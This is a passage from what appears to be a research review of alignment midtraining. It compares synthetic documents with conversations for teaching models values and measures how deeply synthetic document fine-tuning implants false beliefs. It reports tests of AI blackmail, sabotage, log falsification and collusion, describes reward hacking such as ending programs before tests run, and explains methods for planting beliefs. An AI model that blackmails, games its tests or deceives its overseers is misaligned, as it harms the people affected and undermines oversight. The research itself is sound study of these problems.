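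Li and colleagues then varied the number of alignment conversations from 1,250 to 80,000, keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. Documents plus conversations did better than the same conversations alone at almost every size. With the documents, Qwen2.5 reached similar results using about a fortieth as many conversations. Qwen3 needed about a tenth as many when the conversations included written reasoning. With enough of those conversations, Qwen3 almost never behaved harmfully with or without the documents, so the test could no longer distinguish the two versions.

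Using a tenth as many conversations does not necessarily reduce the total amount of training. If each conversation is 500 tokens long, cutting 80,000 conversations to 8,000 removes 36 million tokens, but the documents add 41 million. The Qwen3 result therefore does not show whether documents teach something that conversations can't, or teach the same thing with a similar number of tokens.

The documents didn't replace the conversations in any of these experiments. Li and colleagues report that documents alone worked far less well than documents and conversations together. They think the documents teach the model what the spec requires and why, and the conversations teach it to act accordingly. These results support that explanation better than the stronger claim that documents give the base model a lasting disposition.

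### The same text in both formats

Anthropic's equivalent of a model spec is a constitution for its Claude models. Of the studies comparing documents with conversations, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) matched the content of the two formats most closely. The researchers converted each document in several sets about the constitution into a conversation. Claude wrote a question that a person might reasonably ask about the assistant's values, and the answer was a lightly reworded version of the document, so the two versions should also have been similar in length. The researchers then trained separate models on each version.

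For every set of documents, training on the documents led to better factual recall and fewer made-up claims about the constitution than training on the conversation version. On open-ended questions about values, the documents were only slightly better.

Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why documents work better, but they hypothesize that pretraining gets a model used to learning facts from documents. They suggest that a conversation in which the assistant makes unfamiliar claims about itself can teach the model that the claims are true, but can also teach it that the assistant tends to invent things when asked about this subject, because both lessons lower the loss.

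Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (June 2026) describes a similar gap between what a model knows and how it behaves. The company's interpretability team trained versions of Gemini 3 Flash on documents about an AI with certain good traits, on conversations in which the assistant showed those traits, or on both. Documents worked much better than conversations for teaching the model to name the traits when asked about important values. But early versions that could name the traits often failed to show them in conversation.

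The four tests of conduct differed considerably from the training conversations. In one, the model acted as a therapist while another model, playing a client, tried to get it to confirm increasingly strange delusions. Training on conversations improved results on all four tests. Training on documents improved results on most of them, often adding to the gains from conversations.

So the advantage of documents is clearest on tests of what the model knows about its values, and weakest on tests of how it behaves in conversation. This makes it hard to attribute the large early lead in the animal study to format alone.

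A model trained on example conversations can learn their form along with their content. The Google DeepMind team once trained a model on examples in which the assistant sensibly asked for clarification, and the model then asked for clarification about everything, including "What is 1+1?". Documents may avoid this problem because they describe an answer without giving the model a form to copy. But a model can also overgeneralize from documents. If nearly every document describes a situation that calls for a trait and an AI that then shows it, the model can lower its loss by expecting the trait everywhere. The team suspects that specs work better when they also explain when a trait should give way.

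### Giving reasons in either format

Documents have more room than conversations for explaining why an action is right. If the explanation is what helps, conversations that include one should also generalise well.

Kutasov and colleagues tested this on Claude Sonnet 4, a finished assistant. Their tests put the model in situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They first trained it on conversations in which an AI faced a similar temptation and didn't give in. Then they generated new answers by telling the model that wrote them to think carefully about its ethics, and removed that instruction before training on the answers. The table gives the average rate of misaligned behaviour.

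| Training conversations | Tokens | Misaligned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22 |
| The AI resists a similar temptation | 30 million | 15 |
| The AI resists and reasons about its ethics | about 29 million | about 3 |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1 |
| The AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1 |

The AI did the right thing in every training conversation used for the second and third rows. The two sets of conversations differed mainly in how the AI explained itself, and this change reduced misaligned behaviour from 15% to about 3%.

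The small set of conversations in the last row worked as well as 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test, and did better on a broader assessment of alignment, even though the AI faces no temptation itself in these conversations. A user might run cybersecurity for a power grid and ask how far automated defences should be allowed to act without human approval, and the AI helps the user think through the problem. The quality of the answers was crucial. The rate rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely.

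An experiment with documents by Li and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They wrote three specs around the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third broke them into many more detailed rules. They used the same amount of training data for each. Both longer specs led to better behaviour than the bare rules. Explanations best prevented the model from twisting its own safety rules into a justification for causing harm, which Qwen2.5 did 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with detailed rules and 2% with explanations.

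Reasons therefore help in both documents and conversations. This supports the deflationary answer in one respect, because a developer can get at least part of the benefit of good documents by writing better SFT data. The two formats may still not be interchangeable, and these results can't be used to rank them. The advice conversations were used to train an assistant that already had extensive alignment training, while the document experiments by Kutasov and colleagues mostly started from base models.

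### Constitution documents and reinforcement learning

Kutasov and colleagues also measured how much training on documents before post-training could change a model's behavior. They trained base models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs, then fine-tuned them on a small set of ordinary conversations. With their best large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Adding more documents kept helping, up to about 350 million tokens.

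Many of the stories showed an AI handling an ordinary difficult conversation and narrated its thoughts as it set boundaries or dealt with criticism. None of them were about blackmail. Adding about 30 million tokens of these stories to the other documents reduced misaligned behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The comparison model skipped the document stage, so it had less training as well as different training.

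To see whether the effect lasted, the researchers prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model and trained them with reinforcement learning. One had only general SFT beforehand. The other three had constitution documents followed by general SFT, by SFT focused on avoiding harm, or by SFT on questions about the model's values. The versions with documents started out better aligned and remained so throughout. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that documents and reinforcement learning strengthen each other's effects.

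This is good evidence that the documents' effect lasts under favourable conditions. The reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, and the version without documents improved too. Reinforcement learning on maths or programming would test whether the effect lasts when nothing rewards it, and training that rewards cheating would test whether it lasts when the rewards oppose it. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to prevent a model from learning to cheat when its training encourages cheating.

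After training on the documents, a model gave different answers when the researchers asked about Claude's beliefs and about its own beliefs. Good SFT conversations didn't remove this difference, which Kutasov and colleagues found even in Claude Opus 4.5. Researchers need separate tests to determine whether a model that can describe a character has adopted its beliefs.

### A constitution in a model with 120 billion weights

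Another team measured the same model's behaviour at three successive stages. The team started from the base version of Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA had pretrained on 25 trillion tokens. They extracted 40 values from Anthropic's constitution, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write documents about them, and mixed the documents evenly with high-quality general text. They trained a control model on the general text alone.

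Depending on the version, a model was trained on about 137 or 258 million tokens of constitutional text, at most 0.001% of its earlier training data. Under the relative-dose rule that Lu and colleagues proposed for refusals, so little text would have no effect. The team tested the models right after midtraining, then after SFT, and then after fine-tuning on the GSM8K maths problems.

The models trained on constitutional documents blackmailed less often than the control, by 18.5 points after midtraining, 18.7 after SFT and 17.5 after the maths training. About 95% of the initial difference therefore remained at the end. At all three stages, these models also gave more aligned answers to questions about AI safety, including questions unlike the documents. Training on the documents did not measurably reduce general ability.

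SFT made every model blackmail more, including the control, but left the gap between them almost unchanged.

Other advantages of the documents were no longer reliable after SFT. After midtraining, the models with documents had behaved more consistently with and without monitoring, held to their values better when a user argued with them, and chose better when two values conflicted. The team suspects that documents are good at setting a default but worse at preparing a model to resist pressure. The blackmail result doesn't fit this neatly, because that test also puts the model under pressure, and the team says it is puzzled by the difference.

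Some versions of the documents included a block of reasoning about how to apply the values, and some ordered the values from most to least central. Neither change made a lasting difference. Even the versions without the block explained the constitution's values, so this result does not necessarily contradict the finding that reasons matter. The team also says that its added reasoning may not have been precise enough to teach anything new.

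The study controls for extra training better than most, since its control model had its own midtraining stage. But no model in the study learned the same values from conversations, and the team acknowledges that SFT on the same content might have produced similar gains. The study's post-training was also much smaller than a typical production run and included no preference training or reinforcement learning.

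### Whether the documents have to come first

The table compares how the main experiments placed their documents and what they compared them with.

| Experiment | Model that received the documents | General text mixed in | Comparison with conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alignment midtraining for animals*, format test | Finished assistant | None described | Same value, different content, far fewer tokens |
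| Li and colleagues, cheese | Finished base model | None described | Same conversations without the documents |
| Li and colleagues, email agent | Finished model, apparently an assistant in at least one case | None described | Same conversations without the documents |
| Kutasov and colleagues, format test | Finished base model | None described | Same content, similar length |
| Constitution documents in Nemotron | Finished base model | Half of the mix | None |

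None of these experiments added documents during pretraining, so their results can't show that documents work better when added near its end.

The email-agent experiment raises doubt about whether documents must come before the model becomes an assistant. Baines and colleagues, who reused the released models, identify one of the starting points as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training. If the original experiment also started there, the documents made a large difference even though they came after a full round of post-training. It would then matter that they came before the alignment conversations they were supposed to explain, not that they came before all post-training.

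Training on documents before SFT may also do less damage to the model's abilities. The Google DeepMind team spent weeks training on documents without good results, and often found that this severely damaged the model's abilities. The team suspects that it eventually helped to start from a pretrained model instead of a post-trained one, because document training could then no longer erase what SFT had taught about holding a conversation or using tools. But it changed several things at once and didn't test this one separately. The animal study trained an assistant on documents and found no loss on a test of common-sense sentence completion, but it used few documents and didn't test tool use.

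If that suspicion is right, documents belong before SFT because SFT can then repair the damage they do. That would be a good reason to place them at the end of pretraining even if the base model is no easier to shape then. To separate the effect of position from that of format, researchers would need to teach the same lessons to four models, one for each combination of format (documents or conversations) and position (before or after SFT). All four would need the same number of tokens and the same later training.

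## How deeply document training implants a belief

The clearest advantage of documents over conversations is in teaching a model about its values, but how firmly the model holds what it learns from them is a separate question. In *Believe It or Not*, the most direct study of this question, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on documents asserting false facts and measured belief depth, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one learned in ordinary pretraining. False facts are useful here because a model usually has little other reason to accept them.

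### How the false facts went in

One of the 24 false facts was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). For each fact, the researchers started with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true. A language model then listed types of document that might mention the fact, generated ideas for each type, wrote the documents and revised them once. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained a model on the mix, using LoRA and the next-token loss. This method is called synthetic document fine-tuning.

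Each synthetic document began with a short tag that didn't count towards the loss. Without the tag and the web pages, models tended to bring up the implanted fact where it didn't belong. A model trained on a false story about a drug for a nerve disease might mention the drug in advice about writing a novel.

Slocum and colleagues compared document training with prompting and mechanistic editing. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts arguing for the false fact, and the researchers used the most convincing one. For mechanistic editing, they used AlphaEdit, which finds where a network seems to store an association and rewrites it directly. AlphaEdit is designed for simple swaps, such as making Rome the capital of France, so they had to break each story into single sentences, which put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage.

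Models usually adopted the belief after training on 1 to 5 million tokens of documents. The variety of the documents also mattered. Models trained on 40,000 paraphrases of the original description answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but did much worse when they had to use the fact indirectly.

### Using the fact, defending it and representing it

The first group of tests measured whether a model uses the implanted fact when nobody mentions it. The researchers asked the model trained on the cake documents to estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They asked another model, which had learned a false theory that traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios, to repair a trading algorithm. That model built the theory into its plan and cited the theory's invented discoverer. Document training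 and prompting both led models to use the fact in this way, while mechanistic editing mostly failed. The scores leave out answers that the judge model labelled ambiguous, so they overstate how often the fact shaped an answer.

The second group tested whether the models would keep the belief when challenged. In 2022, voters in Kansas rejected an amendment to remove abortion protections from the state constitution, but the false documents reported that it passed by 52% to 48%. The researchers told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. The prompted model went back to the true result, but the document-trained model repeated the false one and, in a debate with another model, defended it with invented details about rural turnout.

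Longer reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason before answering, changed sides during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The researchers stopped at about 1,200 tokens of reasoning because the model then began repeating itself, so the test is weak evidence about models that can reason productively for much longer. A search tool that returned a detailed true account weakened the beliefs substantially. But a false account from the same tool also persuaded the untrained model, so the effect may reflect trust in search results more than weak belief.

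The third group used linear probes, the simple classifiers that Sam and colleagues trained to recognise harmful text. The researchers trained a probe on true and false statements about ordinary people, companies and places. After document training, the probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. It did the same for prompted models, even though their beliefs did not hold up when challenged, so passing this test is weak evidence that a belief is deeply implanted.

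A stricter version of the test gave better evidence. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, and included 20 facts in the test that they hadn't implanted. They tested a probe on each fact after training it on the other 59. Because the implanted true facts also came from synthetic documents, it was harder for the probe to succeed just by recognising synthetic training. It caught most of the false facts, and the ones it missed were the most plausible.

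| Kind of false fact | Example | Belief under challenge | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Syria's government crushed the December 2024 uprising | Mostly held | Missed all |
| Earlier event | The Kansas amendment passed | Mostly held | Missed three of five |
| Technical claim | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Caught |
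| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Caught |

On most measures, the probability that the untrained model assigned to the false answer explained about 60% of the variation between facts. The gravity model acquired only a partial belief in the inverse cube law. It used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

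The strongest results are also weaker evidence than they seem. The untrained model already leaned towards many of the false recent events, because the researchers had picked real events that were surprising. Document training therefore seemed to implant beliefs most deeply where it had the least to change. When the probe flags an implanted claim, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web text, and the probe may have picked up on traces of that style.

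### Belief or role-play

A model that defends a false fact might only be playing a character who believes it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises this concern about document training and argues that whether a belief holds across contexts probably depends more on its content than on how the model acquired it.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether the document-trained model was only role-playing by telling a model without that training to pretend that a false claim was true. The second model kept up the pretence well on ordinary questions. But when a false answer would have caused real harm, it dropped the claim far more often than the document-trained model did, at least for technical claims and claims about events before the end of its training data. This counts against simple role-play, although the document-trained model could still be playing a role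 in every situation.

The researchers also put a notice at the top of each document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something untrue. Even when the notice listed the false parts, it weakened belief only in the obvious falsehoods. The models could recognise the documents as untrustworthy when asked, but they learned the claims anyway.

Telling the model to pretend during training had a much larger effect. The researchers trained it on conversations with a system prompt that said the facts were false and told it to act as if they were true. When they removed the prompt, the belief disappeared. They suggest the model had learned the facts as part of a role rather than its ordinary answers.

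If these results also hold for conduct, a document that describes an AI's misconduct in order to condemn it could still teach the model that AIs behave that way, and a story the model treats as make-believe could teach it very little. Slocum and colleagues tested neither possibility, because they studied facts rather than values.

### The models were already assistants

The main model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, had finished post-training before it saw any of the documents, as had Qwen3-32B and the smaller Llama model used for the stricter probe. Any depth these beliefs had therefore can't have come from placing the documents in pretraining. The study supports the deflationary answer, because training on 20 million tokens after all of post-training was enough to produce beliefs that passed most of the tests.

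Slocum and colleagues also taught the false facts through conversations between a user and an assistant. These worked as well as documents when the loss included both the user's and the assistant's messages, but belief was weaker when it included only the assistant's replies, as is usual in SFT. Some of the apparent advantage of documents may therefore come from including every token in the loss.

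Position does seem to matter for side effects. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-14B on documents describing a model with a strong concern for animal welfare. One copy got the documents before post-training and another got them afterwards. For a third, the researchers used a shortcut they call grafting, in which they trained the base model on the documents, recorded how its weights changed, and added that change to the finished assistant. The table gives the probability that each model assigned to the documents' invented entities being real, how strongly it showed concern for animal welfare, and its accuracy on school maths problems.

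| Documents | Belief in the invented entities (%) | Behaviour (score out of 100) | Maths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 29 | 82 |
| Before post-training | 94–95 | 46 | 92 |
| After post-training | 94–95 | 66 | 3 |
| Grafted onto the assistant | 94–95 | 72 | 65 |

The belief was equally strong wherever the documents were placed in training, but the behaviour was weaker when post-training came after them. So a belief can survive later training better than the behaviour that goes with it.

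Training the finished assistant on documents also did much more damage. Besides losing its maths ability, it gave made-up names unrelated to the documents a 61% chance of being real. For the model trained on the documents before post-training, the figure was only 5 points above the control's. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because that model's documents were mixed with general text and the finished assistant's apparently weren't. Post-training could also have repaired some of the damage in that model.

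Grafting helps to separate these explanations because no post-training follows the documents, so later repair can't explain a grafted model's advantage over a directly trained one. In another experiment, Nutter and colleagues implanted five false claims in Qwen3-14B and compared a grafted model with a directly trained one that believed the claims about as strongly (82% and 84%). The grafted model stayed close to the untouched assistant in general ability (78 against 79) and in how decisive its preferences between pairs of options were (60 against 65), while the directly trained model fell to 66 and 33.

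The researchers then used the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 to find out which stage of training mattered. They trained four add-ons, one each from the base model, after SFT, after DPO and at the end of post-training, and applied each to the final Instruct model. The three later add-ons reduced the model's ability to tell real names from made-up ones by 23 to 30 points. The add-on from the base model reduced it by less than 3 points, but also produced the intended behaviour less strongly.

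This fits the Google DeepMind team's suspicion that document training can erase what SFT has taught, although these base models were already finished. Part of the damage can be avoided without moving the documents. When Nutter and colleagues put a tag like the one Slocum and colleagues used before each document, the confusion about made-up names largely went away, but the intended behaviour also weakened.

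### From believing to doing

Believing a false baking temperature affects what a model does because assistants already try to give correct recipes, so the belief only has to supply a number. But a model could accept a claim such as "AI assistants report their own errors" and still not apply it to itself, not recognise when it is relevant, or not follow it when other tendencies conflict with it.

Models can be trained on descriptions of a behavior without adopting it. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about invented characters with two habits each. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having friends. After training on the documents alone, the models never discouraged friendships. The researchers then fine-tuned them on conversations that taught only the rubber-duck style, and the models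 began to discourage friendships. Across three characters and two models, the habit missing from the conversations appeared in 23% to 93% of answers. It didn't appear in models that had the same fine-tuning without the documents.

Fine-tuning on a similar habit that wasn't in the documents, such as explaining science in another style, brought out the second habit at most 10% of the time. Instructing the model to adopt the first habit, without further training, brought out the second about half the time. The documents had evidently taught the models what the character does, but the models acted on it only once something led them to take on that character. Documents about AI assistants have an advantage because post-training teaches the model to act as one anyway. Even so, Kutasov and colleagues found that what a model said Claude believes could differ from what it said it believes itself.

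Other evidence suggests that training a model to speak from a point of view changes its behavior more readily than training it on facts that support that view. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed a model's sentiment on direct questions but not its behavior in related tasks. Training on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views did affect a later task. However, the conversations and documents covered different subjects, so the difference in format may not explain the results.

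*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) trained models in the role of an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. The beliefs the models learned about themselves carried over to other roles and affected unrelated tasks in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. For example, models with a negative belief were 9 to 14 points more likely than those with its positive counterpart to stop after being told that an answer was wrong. So a trained belief can change behaviour, at least when the training text expresses it in the first person.

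A belief can also pass tests of depth without guiding what a model learns next. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) studies reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting flaws in the grading, for instance by ending a program before the tests can run. Models that learn to do this in reinforcement learning can become misaligned more broadly. Telling the model during training that the hacks are acceptable largely prevents this broader misalignment, perhaps because hacking no longer implies bad character.

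Jose and Stastny tried to achieve the same thing beforehand with documents. They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 200 million tokens of documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws, ten times as many tokens as Slocum and colleagues used per fact. The model endorsed this view in direct questions, indirect tasks and debates. They then taught it to hack through reinforcement learning on coding problems with faulty tests. It became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The documents had already raised misalignment on one test before reinforcement learning, but the difference remained when they left that test out.

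Document training did work for creating a new association. Jose and Stastny trained the same model on 59 million tokens of documents that described reward hackers as judging actions by their consequences. After the model learned to reward hack, it reasoned about morality this way much more often. Neither the documents nor the hacking had this effect alone. Jose and Stastny conclude that document training can add a link between two traits more easily than it can break one already formed in pretraining.

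This matches the effect of plausibility on false facts. It also suggests that alignment documents will work best where a model has no firm expectation about how an AI behaves, and worst where they have to overturn one. Agreement in conversation is a poor way to tell these cases apart, since the model that Baines and colleagues trained still endorsed its rulebook while choosing profit. Jose and Stastny tested only one model, after its post-training, so their result doesn't show whether spreading the same documents through pretraining could have prevented the link between hacking and misalignment.

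## What later training does to dispositions placed late

Post-training can support what late documents teach, contradict it, or be unrelated to it. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning rewarded the same harmless conduct that the documents encouraged, and the documents' effect lasted. Two other studies from 2026 tested harder conditions. OpenAI followed its documents with reasoning training unrelated to safety. Baines and colleagues followed theirs with fine-tuning examples that either left the model's motive unclear or contradicted the motive the documents taught.

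### Reasoning training after 340 million tokens of stories

OpenAI made three versions of a base model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025. One version was trained on 230,000 of the Tice documents about aligned AI, and another on the same number about misaligned AI. The third skipped this stage. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on maths, coding and other problems with checkable answers. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have strengthened or hidden the documents' effect. The finished models did about equally well on science and programming tests.

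The researchers then tested the models in three settings, each less like the documents than the one before.

| Setting | Examples of tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | The questions from the Tice study | Best with aligned documents, worst with misaligned ones |
| Chat | Deception, blackmail, following OpenAI's Model Spec | Little difference between aligned and misaligned documents on five of seven tests |
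| Agentic tasks | Falsifying logs, cheating on impossible coding problems | No significant difference on average |

On the multiple-choice questions, the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues found, and smaller still on the questions drawn from a textbook. All three models also scored much higher than Tice and colleagues' models, which left less room for the documents to help. OpenAI writes in its introduction that the effects of the misaligned documents tend to disappear after reasoning training, but it reports a clear difference on these questions in its results section. So some of the effect survived, and the larger problem was that it generalised poorly.

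Oddly, in the chat results, models trained on either kind of document were at least as well aligned on every test as the model trained on neither. The model trained on stories about misaligned AI did best on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Aligned documents had a clear advantage only on blackmail, where the constitution documents also had their most durable effect in Nemotron.

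OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind make alignment failures more salient to a model, so it learns good conduct more efficiently from reinforcement learning. It also says the documents may have made the models better at recognizing tests, which would improve their scores without improving their alignment. A simpler explanation is that any extra training on documents would have helped, since the third model had none. Training a version on 340 million tokens about another subject would have tested that explanation.

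On the agentic tasks, the model trained on aligned documents did best on two tests, which checked whether models would collude with another agent or falsify logs. It did worst on a test of checking long documents. Reinforcement learning could have erased a broad disposition, or the documents may never have produced one. The second seems more likely, because Tice and colleagues designed the documents around multiple-choice dilemmas, and the effect on those dilemmas survived the same reinforcement learning.

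OpenAI lists several changes that might give better results, including training on more tokens and using documents that demonstrate behaviour or explain a model's spec. It chose midtraining because changes there are easier to test safely than changes to pretraining, and developers are more likely to adopt them. The experiment didn't test placing the documents earlier, so OpenAI's suggestion that their effects might then last better remains a hypothesis.

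### Helpfulness data and coding data

The subject of later training may matter even when it is unrelated to the earlier documents. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama model that had trained on 3,000 documents about compassion for animals. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 general requests and answers, and another on 5,000 coding examples.

On 30 English questions about the treatment of animals, the score fell from 60.2% to 35.7% after training on general helpfulness data. After training on coding data it was 65.2%, not significantly different from the starting score. Reinforcement learning lowered the score with both kinds of prompts, but less with coding prompts. The researchers' explanation is that helpfulness data changes the parts of the model that express values, which coding data mostly leaves alone.

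But the study had no control model trained without the compassion documents, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from losing what the model had learned from them. After fine-tuning on general data, the model's score on English questions about other kinds of moral reasoning also fell, from 58.0% to 46.4%. It may simply have learned to write plainer answers that mention fewer considerations. Seawell and colleagues also conclude that values from midtraining lie deeper than what post-training adds, partly because the gap between their two models appeared in other languages too. Without that control, the gap could reflect the fine-tuning data alone.

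### A dispatcher with two possible motives

Baines and colleagues controlled both the documents and the later training. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading runs to ships' crews. A clerk can choose a crew for either of two motives, which they call Charter and Coin.

The Charter is a set of rules based loosely on fairness. A crew qualifies for a run if it has enough skill, has made fewer than three runs that week and has any specialty the run requires. Among the crews that qualify, the run goes to the one with the fewest runs that year, with further rules for ties. The Coin motive is to make the most profit, which means choosing the crew with the lowest total quote. None of the Charter's rules involve price, so the researchers could make the two motives agree or disagree by changing only the quotes.

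In one example, five crews bid for a run of difficulty 4, and only Kest has enough skill. Kest also has the lowest quote, which works out to 405 coins, against 510 for the next crew. Choosing Kest is correct under either motive, so the model can learn how to do the task from this example without learning which motive is behind the choice.

Training had three stages:

1. In midtraining, a finished base model trained on documents about clerks who follow the Charter, or on documents about clerks who maximise profit. These were manuals, news articles, incident reports and the like, mixed equally with general text. A control model saw only general text.
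2. In instruction tuning, every model trained on 100 million tokens of ordinary conversations.
3. In what the researchers call elicitation fine-tuning, every model trained on 8,192 examples of the dispatch task.

The researchers then gave the models new cases in which the motives led to different crews. The main model was GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion weights. It trained four times on roughly 47.5 million tokens of documents, which gives the paper's total of 190 million tokens.

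### What 164 contrary examples did

When all 8,192 examples were ambiguous, the documents had a strong effect. The model with Charter documents followed the Charter in 90% of cases, and the model with Coin documents chose the most profitable crew in 92%. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the motives favored different choices and the assistant followed one of them. The table gives the percentage of choices that followed the Charter.

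| Midtraining documents | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90 | 13 | 92 |
| None (control) | 37 | 5 | 77 |
| Coin | 5 | 0 | 38 |

With 2% of the examples favouring profit, the rate at which the model with Charter documents followed the Charter fell from 90% to 13%. The control's rate also fell, from 37% to 5%, so the advantage from the documents shrank from 53 points to 8. Part of this is a floor effect, because the control had little further to fall. But the advantage also shrank when measured in odds, from about 15 times the control's odds of following the Charter to about 3 times.

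The paper gives three sizes for the contrary data: 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens. The number of examples, 164, is clearer. Each is 300 to 1,200 tokens long, so together they contain at least 49,000 tokens, and the 45,000 figure seems too small. The model saw each example twice, so the 80,000 and 180,000 figures may be roughly the same data counted once and twice. Only the assistant's reply counted towards the loss, and it is about 2% of each example, so at most a few thousand tokens directly taught the model to choose profit.

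Adding more documents gave little protection. With about 20 million, 190 million and a billion tokens of Charter documents, GLM-4.5-Air followed the Charter in 15%, 13% and 17% of cases after the contrary examples, though the smallest run used a slightly different recipe. In Google's Gemma 3 model with 27 billion weights, the rate was 5% with Charter documents and 10% without them, so the documents no longer gave an advantage. These results fit badly with any rule that more late documents produce more resistance.

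Baines and colleagues write that 2% of contrary examples reversed the preference in both directions, but the GLM model with Coin documents still chose profit slightly more often than the Charter, by 46% to 38%. The control chose profit in only 9% of cases after the same examples, so the Coin model's lead over it was 37 points, the same as before the contrary examples. In the 27-billion-weight Gemma model, that lead fell from 37 points to 6. The researchers trained most models only once, so the GLM exception could be chance. It could also mean that a late disposition lasts better when it agrees with something the base model already tends to do.

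### Reciting the Charter and choosing profit

Baines and colleagues compared two GLM models trained on the same Charter documents. One was then fine-tuned only on ambiguous examples, and the other on the mix in which 2% of examples favoured profit. The two were nearly indistinguishable in conversation. They did equally well on a quiz about the Charter's rules, and listed about the same number of the Charter's criteria when asked how they would choose a crew.

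The two models also applied the Charter equally often where it didn't belong, for example when asked how to choose between two equally qualified nurses. They gave similar answers to general questions that set a rule against profit, such as whether to honour a fairness policy towards a supplier when another supplier is cheaper. But in the dispatch task, one followed the Charter in 90% of cases and the other in 13%.

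After fine-tuning on the contrary examples, the rate of following the Charter also dropped sharply as the Charter's choice became more expensive. Price had little effect on that rate among models fine-tuned on ambiguous examples.

The contrary examples therefore changed how the model behaved in the task, but not its knowledge or stated preferences. This extends the distinction, discussed earlier for false facts, between what a model believes and what it does.

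In an experiment with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, telling the model at test time to act as an AI dispatcher, or to follow the Charter by name, didn't help significantly. Only a prompt containing the full rules made a significant difference.

### Rules that appear only in the documents

Fine-tuning examples can't cover every situation, and a major hope for late documents is that they will fill the gaps. Baines and colleagues tested this with the Charter's own rules. Seven of the rules can decide between crews, but two of them, the weekly limit on runs and a tie-break that favours crews with more deferrals, never decided the answer in any fine-tuning example. All the fine-tuning examples in this experiment followed the Charter, so the later training supported the documents.

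Models with and without Charter documents learned the other five rules almost perfectly, so for those the documents were unnecessary. On the two missing rules, the results were:

| Model | Without Charter documents (%) | With Charter documents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 19 | 53 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 26 | 37 |

The researchers call this generalisation weak and inconsistent. The 34-point gain in GLM-4.5-Air is still substantial, and the fine-tuning examples could not have produced it. But a model that follows a rule half the time hasn't learned it reliably, especially when all the surrounding training encouraged the same behaviour.

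About half of the Charter documents contained worked examples, in which a clerk goes through the figures and picks a crew. The others only described the rules and their purpose. When the researchers replaced the worked examples of the two missing rules with the same amount of description, the gain from the documents shrank in both models.

In a similar experiment on a smaller Gemma model, with 12 billion weights, one set of documents described the Charter's rules without any worked examples. After ambiguous fine-tuning, the control followed the Charter in 22% of cases, the model trained on ordinary Charter documents in 65%, and the model trained on descriptions alone in 37%. Most of the effect depended on the worked examples. This supports the deflationary answer, because a document that works through a case and reaches a decision is quite close to a fine-tuning example. It also means late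 documents can do less to teach conduct that nobody knows how to demonstrate.

The researchers found a less favourable result with Python 4, a fictional programming language whose rules include ending every line with two semicolons and writing large numbers with underscores. They trained models on documents about the language, then fine-tuned them on programs that used only four of the eight rules tested. The table shows how often the models used the other four when a problem required one.

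| Model | Before the programs (%) | After 256 training examples (%) | After 1,024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 12 billion weights | 47.7 | 25.2 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 59.6 | 59.2 | 24.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 74.6 | 67.8 | 49.6 |

None of the programs contradicted the four missing rules, but they didn't use them either, and the models gradually stopped using them too. This may be a more realistic danger than contrary examples, because ordinary post-training data doesn't cover most of what alignment documents describe. Larger models lost less, but they also trained on more documents in this comparison, so the difference can't be attributed to size alone. When all three models trained on the same number of document tokens, the GLM model fell from 40.6% to 10.5%, while the larger Gemma model fell from 49.2% to 26.2%.

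### Reinforcement learning on the ambiguous task

For a reinforcement learning test, Baines and colleagues needed a model that could reason, so they added the weight change from training on the documents to Google's finished 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 assistant. They then trained the assistant on ambiguous dispatch problems, rewarding correct answers.

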